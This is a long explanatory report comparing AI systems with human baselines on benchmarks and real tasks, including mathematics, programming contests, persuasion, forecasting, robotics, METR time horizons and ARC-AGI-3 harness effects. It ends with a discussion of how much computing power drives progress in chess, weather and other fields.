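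*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids hidden failures by fixing the questions in advance. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked 68 of the 652 open problems on a website devoted to the questions of Paul Erdős. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of 300 dollars per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent) that mathematicians had not solved, and failed on the other 66. AI therefore outperforms the best people on difficult problems with known answers, but only occasionally in research.

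Mathematicians are using AI systems more. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and that 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Programming contests

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives university teams of three people five hours and one computer to solve a set of new problems. A solution counts only if the program passes all the judges' hidden tests. At the world final in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems and Google's solved ten. The best of the 139 human teams, from St Petersburg State University, solved eleven.

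Contamination is very unlikely to explain this result, because the problems were new and the organisers ran the judging. But the resources were unequal, since a human team shares one keyboard while a company can run many copies of a model at once. OpenAI also used two models, with GPT-5 solving eleven problems and an experimental model solving the hardest one.

In another kind of contest, programmers compete to find the best solution to a problem with no perfect answer, such as planning delivery routes. An AI system's ranking in these contests depends on how performance is measured. *ALE-Bench* (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on past contests from AtCoder, a Japanese organiser. The model's rating placed it in the top 11.8 percent of contestants, but its average performance placed it only in the top 22.3 percent. AtCoder's rating formula gives extra weight to a contestant's best results, which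 favours a model that does very well on some problems and poorly on others.

In July 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won AtCoder's ten-hour final, and OpenAI's entry came second. In December an AI agent from Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's four-hour contests against about 800 people. The shorter format probably helped, since *ALE-Bench* found that AI usually did better in short contests than in long ones.

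### Science questions

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers, written by people who had doctorates or were studying for them. Experts in a question's subject scored 81.2 percent in the original study, and doctoral-level experts whom OpenAI recruited later scored 69.7 percent. Highly educated people from other fields scored 21.9 percent even with internet access, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

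That last figure is misleading. The test's designers chose the Diamond questions partly because experts had answered them correctly and most non-experts had not, which raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts'. The experts OpenAI recruited played no part in the selection, so their score of 69.7 percent is probably the fairer figure.

OpenAI's o3 had already reached 87.7 percent in December 2024, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0 percent, and the five other models in OpenAI's table all score above 92. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any level of effort, so the figures are slightly high. The questions have been public since 2023, so some models may have learned answers in training. That could explain a few points but probably not the whole lead, since all six models, from three companies, beat even the better expert group by more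 than 11 points.

The format matters more than the leaked answers. Scientists seldom choose between four options, and a high score shows only that a model can recognise or calculate a known answer. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) makes a related objection about professional exams. A student who passes the bar exam will probably be a competent lawyer, because people who learn the material usually also gain the understanding the job requires, but there is no reason to assume that this is true of AI.

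### Abstract puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 tests reasoning that requires almost no specialised knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, tried the puzzles on about 400 members of the public, who averaged 60 percent, but each puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts.

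The human baseline is therefore 60 percent for an average person and 100 percent for a group whose best attempts are counted. AI scored below 5 percent on both measures when ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* still listed the test among people's strengths in July 2026 because it relied on an early score. GPT-6 Astra now scores 95.0 percent by OpenAI's count, far above the average person. Nobody has published a baseline for people who are exceptionally good at such puzzles, and many of them would presumably also score above 90 percent.

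### Forecasting

Forecasting tests largely avoid contamination, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasters commit themselves. A common measure is the Brier score,

(1/n) Σ (p − o)²,

where n is the number of questions, p is the probability that a forecaster gives an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

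In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI models with those of the public and of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The best models had already passed the typical member of the public, but the superforecasters were still ahead. They scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. A straight-line extrapolation suggested that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with an uncertainty interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

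Forecasting company earnings is a more recent but weaker test. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, reports that AI from the start-up Samaya beat Wall Street's estimates 40 times out of 50. About three-quarters of large American companies report earnings above the analysts' consensus, partly because they steer analysts towards targets they can beat. A program that always guessed slightly above the consensus would therefore have come closer about 37 times out of 50 without knowing anything about the companies. This makes a coin toss too low a bar, even though coin tosses would produce a result as good as Samaya's only about once in 84,000 tries.

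### Persuasion

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities made an unusual effort to find and motivate good human opponents for AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with people who chatted about something unrelated.

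| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | £12 | none | 4.7 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | topics a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 16 hours of research, 7 of practice | 9.7 points |
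| AI models | | | | about 13 points |

Every group except the random members of the public also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the topics themselves. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The team estimated each person's persuasiveness separately and found nobody who clearly surpassed the AI.

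Speed seems to explain the whole gap. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. Whether the claims were true made little difference. Speed is an advantage in text chats, but it doesn't show that the AI argues better sentence by sentence. The advantage may not carry over to speech or to conversations between people who know each other.

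The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. Among participants who answered again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

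### Professional work

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and completed them. Other experts in each occupation then compared the professionals' work with the AI's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December and 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

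Ties count in the AI's favour, so a score of 50 percent means it did slightly worse than the professionals, but a score of 83 percent means it did clearly better. The tasks come with complete instructions and allow one attempt, whereas much of a professional's work is finding out what the client wants and revising the result. OpenAI also designed the test and published the scores.

*AppSci-Bench* requires more of that back-and-forth, because participants must question a simulated business user before they build anything. Its AI agent did worse than the better of the two human participants on most tasks. Those participants also had AI help, and two people are a very small sample, so the result is better evidence about the value of combining people with AI than about whether people or AI do better alone.

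In a study in *Science*, independent researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on medical diagnosis, using the records of real emergency patients. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that the model's diagnoses were more accurate than those of two experienced physicians who had the same information. The model received only text, while a doctor at the bedside can also see and hear the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubts that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

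AI has also scored well at reviewing research papers. Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors preferred AI-written reviews to those of well-paid experts in the large majority of blind comparisons. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) notes that an AI model, GPT-5.5, judged the 132 comparisons in its title. A model may like the style of other models, so the editors' verdict is more convincing. The study did not test whether the reviews led to better publication decisions.

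A study led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California found a larger gap, but its human baseline was weaker. His team gave 15 models three medical papers containing deliberate errors. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96 percent of the errors, while the 607 reviewers who had read the same papers for a 2008 study found 27 percent. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* explains that the comparison is unfair because nobody had asked the reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one bad enough to reject the paper. The AI's score looks sound, since performance was just as high on trials published in 2026.

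### Protein structures and weather

Some AI systems do scientific work that people could never do unaided, so their rivals are other programs and the experts who run them. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has asked research groups to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its main score is

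GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the measured position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median of 92.4, and scores around 90 are roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. The typical error in its protein backbones was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next-best group. AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins that change shape or have no fixed one.

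In weather forecasting, computers overtook manual methods decades ago by solving the equations of physics, as the ENIAC team had begun to do. Newer AI models learn from records of past weather instead. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than the leading European physics-based model on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures, and it made a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip. It still relied on the older systems for its training data and its description of the current weather.

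Hurricane forecasting allows a comparison with people because specialists at the US National Hurricane Center study many models before issuing an official forecast. In a preliminary analysis of the 2025 Atlantic season, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami found that a Google DeepMind model had predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts. One season contains few storms, so this lead is less certain than the one over the physics models.

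### The three classes

Some of the placements in the table are debatable. No group of people has attempted Tier 4 of FrontierMath, but the benchmark is in the top class because the known human scores on easier problems are so much lower. Persuasion would drop out of that class if the AI had to write at human speed. Forecasting may soon move up, if it hasn't already. GPQA Diamond can't show whether AI knows more than the best scientists, because a leading specialist might also score close to 100 percent in their own subject.

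| Class | Task | Human baseline | AI result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the best people | ICPC programming final | 11 of 12 problems, best of 139 teams | 12 of 12, September 2025 | contest organisers |
| Above the best people | FrontierMath Tier 4 | none; 35% for eight teams combined on easier problems | 97.6%, September 2026 | OpenAI, on Epoch AI's test |
| Above the best people | Persuasion by text | 9.7 points, coached elite debaters | about 13 points, 2026 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
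| Above the best people | Protein structure | error of 2.8 ångströms, next-best group | about 1 ångström, 2020 | CASP |
| Above the best people | Hurricane tracks | official US forecasts | smaller errors, 2025 | McNoldy |
| Above typical experts | GPQA Diamond | 69.7% and 81.2%, two groups of experts | 96.0%, September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Above typical experts | GDPval office tasks | experienced professionals | as good or better in 83.0% of comparisons, March 2026 | OpenAI |
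| Above typical experts | Diagnosis from emergency records | two experienced physicians | more accurate, April 2026 | Harvard and Beth Israel |
| Above typical experts | Reviews of research papers | well-paid experts | preferred in most comparisons, 2026 | Harvard |
| Above ordinary people only | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 60%, average test-taker | 95.0%, September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Above ordinary people only | Forecasting world events | typical member of the public; superforecasters at 0.081 | 0.101 (lower is better), October 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |

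## Where do people still do better?

People still do better than machines at household chores, long projects with loosely defined goals, and learning from small amounts of data. During 2026, people lost their lead at learning unfamiliar puzzle games. Their lead at chores is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

### Moravec's paradox and its critics

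In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already play checkers as well as an adult but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement in animals. Abstract thought, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is much newer, and he guessed that it is less than 100,000 years old. On this view, people find mathematics difficult because their brains are poor at it, so machines can outperform them more easily.

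Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a skill's age can't fully explain whether people still do it better than machines. Communication is an old skill, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds that the skill must also have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction. Natural selection then leaves little difference between individuals, which is why such skills look easy. Nearly everyone can walk across a cluttered room, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. He concludes that AI will tend to take over first the tasks at which the best people far outperform the average. In December 2024 he expected AI to take over mathematics, research and software engineering before plumbing, car repair and surgery. The results in mathematics and programming since then fit that order.

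The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. He argues that nobody has tested it, because a test would need a fair sample of all tasks. AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they fit the paradox automatically. Recognising objects in photographs was a standard example of the paradox until neural networks learned to do it around 2012.

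Narayanan thinks the important difference is between closed and open tasks. Chess has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games and find out immediately who won, but it can't get such quick, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. If movement itself is the problem, as in Moravec's account, robots should struggle everywhere, but if openness is the problem, as in Narayanan's, they should do well in factories and badly in homes.

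### Robots in factories and homes

Robots have become fairly reliable at handling familiar objects in a fixed place. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines in 2026 with a 96 percent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At that rate, a robot sorting one part a minute would still fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift.

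Robots do much worse at household tasks. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams trained a simulated robot to do 50 of them, most of which an ordinary adult could do without practice. The winning team scored 26 percent. Because that score includes partial credit, its robot completed at most about a quarter of its attempts.

Robots can improve with practice. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described robots that learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes through their own attempts and human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this training roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the work done per hour.

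General-purpose models have also begun to control robots. In the RoboDojo test, a model moves a simulated two-armed robot using images from the robot's cameras. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, against 29.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 ten weeks earlier. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically for robots, and that its skills extend to robot tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do, in an announcement quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

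If a better general model quickly becomes a better robot controller, movement and reasoning are less separate than Moravec's explanation implies. But Anthropic itself reported the comparison, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes real objects hard to handle, such as cloth that folds unpredictably or a wet glass that slips.

Driving also requires fast perception and movement, but Narayanan says self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers. Progress was slow. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and the companies still choose where their cars operate. Overall, the evidence fits his distinction between closed and open tasks better than the idea that movement is always hard for machines.

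Machines are catching up with people in manual work, quickly in simulation and more slowly in homes. More computing power would help, because it allows larger models and more simulated practice, but data on physical contact seem to be scarcer. Language models learned from text that people had already written, and no comparable record of human movements exists. The company Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of real handling data. That is about 46 years of a person's waking time, and most people learn household tasks such as loading a dishwasher with less experience.

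### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a California research organisation that tests AI models, has measured how long a task can be before an AI agent usually fails at it. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR first timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took them between one second and 16 hours. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, METR fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

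p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon, h × 4^(−1/b), which is always shorter than h.

A model's 50 percent and 80 percent horizons can differ greatly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only 3 hours 6 minutes. If the first figure were exactly 16 hours, the curve's slope, b, would be about 0.85, which would put the 90 percent horizon at about 70 minutes and the 99 percent horizon at about 4 minutes. The 99 percent figure is very rough, because a few badly designed tasks could produce a 1 percent failure rate on their own, but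 it shows why a model with a long horizon may still need supervision.

Accumulating mistakes explain part of the difference. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might have the same chance of making a fatal error in each minute of work. Its success rate would then halve with every additional h of task length, and the 80 percent horizon would be 0.32h, or about 5 hours for Mythos Preview. The measured value is lower, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the model fails at some short ones and succeeds at some long ones.

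GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in 2023, and GPT-5's was 214 minutes in 2025. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, but METR (2026) estimates that they have doubled every 89 days since 2024. That estimate predates a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. The original paper attributes most of the growth to models becoming more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes, reasoning and using tools.

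METR can no longer measure the best models precisely. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its current set take a person eight hours or more, so it regards measurements of time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. It has also had to estimate how long people would take on many of the longest tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concluded that the abilities most useful for AI research were still improving quickly but becoming harder to measure.

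### What a long time horizon leaves out

The 16-hour horizon is based on how long METR's tasks took people who were skilled but new to the particular project. When METR compared such people with the programmers who maintained a piece of software, the newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long to make the same changes. Someone who knows the project well could therefore do sixteen hours of a newcomer's work in as little as one to three hours, so a model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for two working days. People gain this familiarity over months in a job, and an AI agent often starts without it.

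METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The original study rated tasks for "messiness", such as unclear goals or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messy tasks than task length alone would predict. However, models improved at a similar rate on both kinds of task.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other tests and found that horizons for using a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming but were growing at a similar rate.

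The original OSWorld test, in which an agent tries to complete short tasks in ordinary office and web programs, shows how fast such a gap can close. When the test appeared in 2024, people completed 72 percent of the tasks and the best model 12 percent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75 percent for GPT-5.4.

On OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor with longer tasks, the best system fully completed only 20.6 percent of them in June 2026. Small mistakes add up over a long task, so a modest gain in reliability can raise the score quickly. An agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time completes a 50-step task about 22 percent of the time, but at 99 percent it completes the task about 60 percent of the time. The June result predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it probably understates what AI can do now. Some developers report higher scores, but these give partial credit for unfinished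 tasks and are not comparable.

More computing power could plausibly close this gap. Programming and computer use include many tasks that a program can check, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts.

### Open-ended research

Research is harder to check, because a researcher has to decide which questions matter and when an answer is convincing. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't have read the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their findings, but the original authors rejected both results. A test with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

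Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may not be neutral judges of a rival answer to their own question. But there is similar evidence for a newer model. In a biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, experts estimated that teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing work that was only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations.

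Despite these weaknesses, AI can speed up research that people direct. Mowshowitz also reports that METR estimates AI has made research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. If AI did some of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, it would need to do 47 percent of the work to reach a factor of 1.9, and 67 percent to reach a factor of 3. People would still do the rest at their old speed, which would limit how fast the research could go.

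The gap in research is narrowing, since models now do work that took engineers days, but nobody knows how fast because there is no reliable measure of judgement. More computing power is less certain to help here than in programming. A company that runs a thousand times as many experiments can't easily get a thousand times as many expert opinions on whether the results were worth having.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

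ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a person or machine can learn in an unfamiliar setting. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player must experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions the player needs compared with people.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public tried the games, and at least some people can solve each one. But OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

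When the test appeared in March 2026, no model reached 1 percent. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra received scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on the same day, playing the same games with different harnesses.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It gives the model the current state of the game, passes the model's action back to the game, and determines how much of the model's earlier work remains available. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes, and its private reasoning is discarded after each move. A person playing under these conditions would forget their train of thought after every move and have to rely on a notepad. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model keeps its private reasoning, and the software compresses the record when it becomes too long,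 a step called compaction.

OpenAI had found the same effect with its previous model. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with ARC Prize's original harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3 percent and wrote a sixth as much text. The original harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

Developers can set how much a model reasons before it acts. The table gives Astra's scores at four settings.

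| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and the most reasoning. Memory mattered more than extra reasoning. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $18,800, less than the $26,100 for the run that scored 62.7 percent.

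The lower figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all used the same simple interface. Many news reports instead compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made this mistake in its launch coverage.

The higher figure is better for comparing Astra with people, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline was the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes those who gave up. Astra did better than a typical successful player. However, ARC Prize had not selected its testers for skill at puzzles, and nobody has shown that Astra beats the best people.

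The gap closed within six months in games of this kind. Better models and better memory both contributed. Computing power alone can't explain the improvement, because the score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent while costs fell. People are still much cheaper, as the money spent on the better run would have paid human testers for more than a thousand attempts. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, and cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most unfamiliar situations in life.

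### Learning from less data

People need far less language than machines do to become fluent. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much language as a child hears. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

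Part of the difference reflects what the model learned. Llama 3.1 can answer questions about law, medicine and programming in several languages, which no 13-year-old can. Learning grammar alone requires much less text. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the best entry learned from 100 million words and did better on the contest's language tests than models trained on trillions. But its developers trained it on the same text many times, partly substituting computing power for data.

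Children also learn from what they see. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent about 10^14 bytes to the brain, several times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. Counting visual data makes the comparison less one-sided, but children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't account for most of children's efficiency with language.

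Inherited knowledge is another possible explanation, but Erdil argues that the genome is too small to contain much of it. He puts the genome at about 400 megabytes and the information in the brain's 100 trillion connections at about 100 terabytes, about 250,000 times as much. Genes could specify the brain's general structure, some instincts and a way of learning, but the brain must acquire most of its detailed knowledge during life.

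Erdil concludes that the brain has better learning methods for some tasks. He estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^23 to 10^25 operations by age 30. Training Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the model used at least as much computation as a person, and far more text. The brain estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a lack of computing power is not why machines learn less efficiently.

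The gap has widened as measured by training text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and four years later Meta used about 50 times as many for Llama 3.1. But a trained model can learn a new task from very few examples, as Astra did with the puzzle games. Unlike a person, who still knows a game the day after learning it, the model loses what it learned when the session ends unless the software saves notes for the next one, because this kind of learning usually doesn't change its parameters.

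More computing power can partly make up for inefficient learning when a model can generate its own practice. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt millions of new problems while a computer checks the answers. It can't learn to run a school or look after a patient in the same way, because the results arrive slowly and no program can grade them.

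## Does more computing power make AI systems more capable?

More computing power makes AI systems more capable, but steady improvement requires multiplying that power again and again. Better programs, better data and new training methods have also contributed a great deal, though some of the most important methods improve results only on large machines.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for computing power in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin".

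In "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton argues that AI researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and simpler methods that used far more computation overtook theirs. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers preferred the approach that lost. His examples include chess, Go and a 1970s speech-recognition contest in which statistical programs beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. He concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they are given.

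Sutton chose his examples in hindsight and gives no figures. Deep Blue fits his argument only partly, since it also relied heavily on human chess knowledge. AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, fits much better. Ideas still matter in Sutton's argument, since search and learning were themselves ideas. His point is that the most valuable ideas let a program use more computation.

### Computing power and performance in five fields

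Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, put numbers on the effect. They collected records of computing power and performance in five fields, some going back to the 1950s, and fitted a line to each:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power).

The slope b is the gain in performance associated with ten times as much computing power. The table also shows how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for.

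| Field | Gain with 10 times the computing power | Variation accounted for | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

A player rated 242 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about 80 percent against them. In all five fields, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. The US weather agency, NOAA, had almost a trillion times as much computing power in 2017 as in 1956. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit. The calculations themselves partly explain why progress takes so much computing power.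 Looking one move further ahead in chess multiplies the number of positions to consider, and halving the grid spacing of a weather model in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation.

The percentages probably overstate the effect of hardware alone. Programs improved over the same decades as computers, so some of the improvement that the fitted line attributes to computing power came from better programming. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures include the changes in algorithms needed to use bigger machines. As evidence that computing power is a cause, they point out that NOAA's engineers test a larger model by letting it run past its deadline, and buy a faster machine only if the forecast improves. Such tests show that computing power helps, but they don't measure how much of the past improvement came from it.

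Two of the five results are weak. For protein folding, the team read about 200 papers but found usable figures for computing power in only five cases, including both versions of AlphaFold, which also introduced new methods. The oil result covers only BP, because the data for three other companies were too sparse or too implausible to use. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. The model estimates that each tenfold increase raised BP's success rate in finding oil by 43 percentage points, so this growth would have raised it by almost 230 points. That figure makes sense only together with the model's other estimate, that the success rate would have fallen by 14 points a year if computing power had stayed the same.

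### Old chess programs on new computers

In chess, running an old program on a new computer can separate the effects of hardware and software. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the blogger hippke (2021) matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on the same modern machine. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which puts it about 941 Elo points behind.

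Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 1994 computer, and Stockfish was rated 3,630 on a modern one. The experiment implies that Rebel would be rated 2,689 on modern hardware, so a computer roughly 200 times as fast closes only 274 points of the 1,215-point gap. A second experiment compared a 2013 version of Stockfish with a 2021 version. Laskos's forum post *Progress in 30 years by four intervals of 7-8 years* gives similar estimates for earlier programs.

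| Period | Total gain in Elo | Gain from hardware | Hardware's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1994 | 280 | 150 | 54% | Laskos |
| 1994–2002 | 400 | 300 | 75% | Laskos |
| 2013–2021 | 379 | 189 | 50% | hippke |
| 1994–2020 | 1,215 | 274 | 23% | hippke |

Hardware accounts for at least half of the gain in each short period but less than a quarter over the long one. According to hippke, an old program benefits less and less from each increase in speed. Rebel gained about 120 points for every tenfold increase in speed, half the rate that Thompson and colleagues found across successive generations of programs. This suggests about half of the gain they associate with computing power depended on programmers learning to use it.

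Software looks even more important when a new program runs on an old computer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC, about ten years before PC programs actually reached that level. When hippke slowed Stockfish 13 down, it matched Rebel while examining 20,000 positions per move to Rebel's 16 million, so the better software was equivalent to an 800-fold increase in speed. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* describes a comparison by the programmer Bob Hyatt, in which his program Crafty gained 360 Elo points over 15 years on the same hardware.

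No single percentage can therefore describe how much of the progress in chess came from faster computers. Faster computers let programs search more deeply, and better software made that worthwhile. Faster computers also helped developers improve the software, because Stockfish's developers test each proposed change over thousands of games.

### Scaling laws

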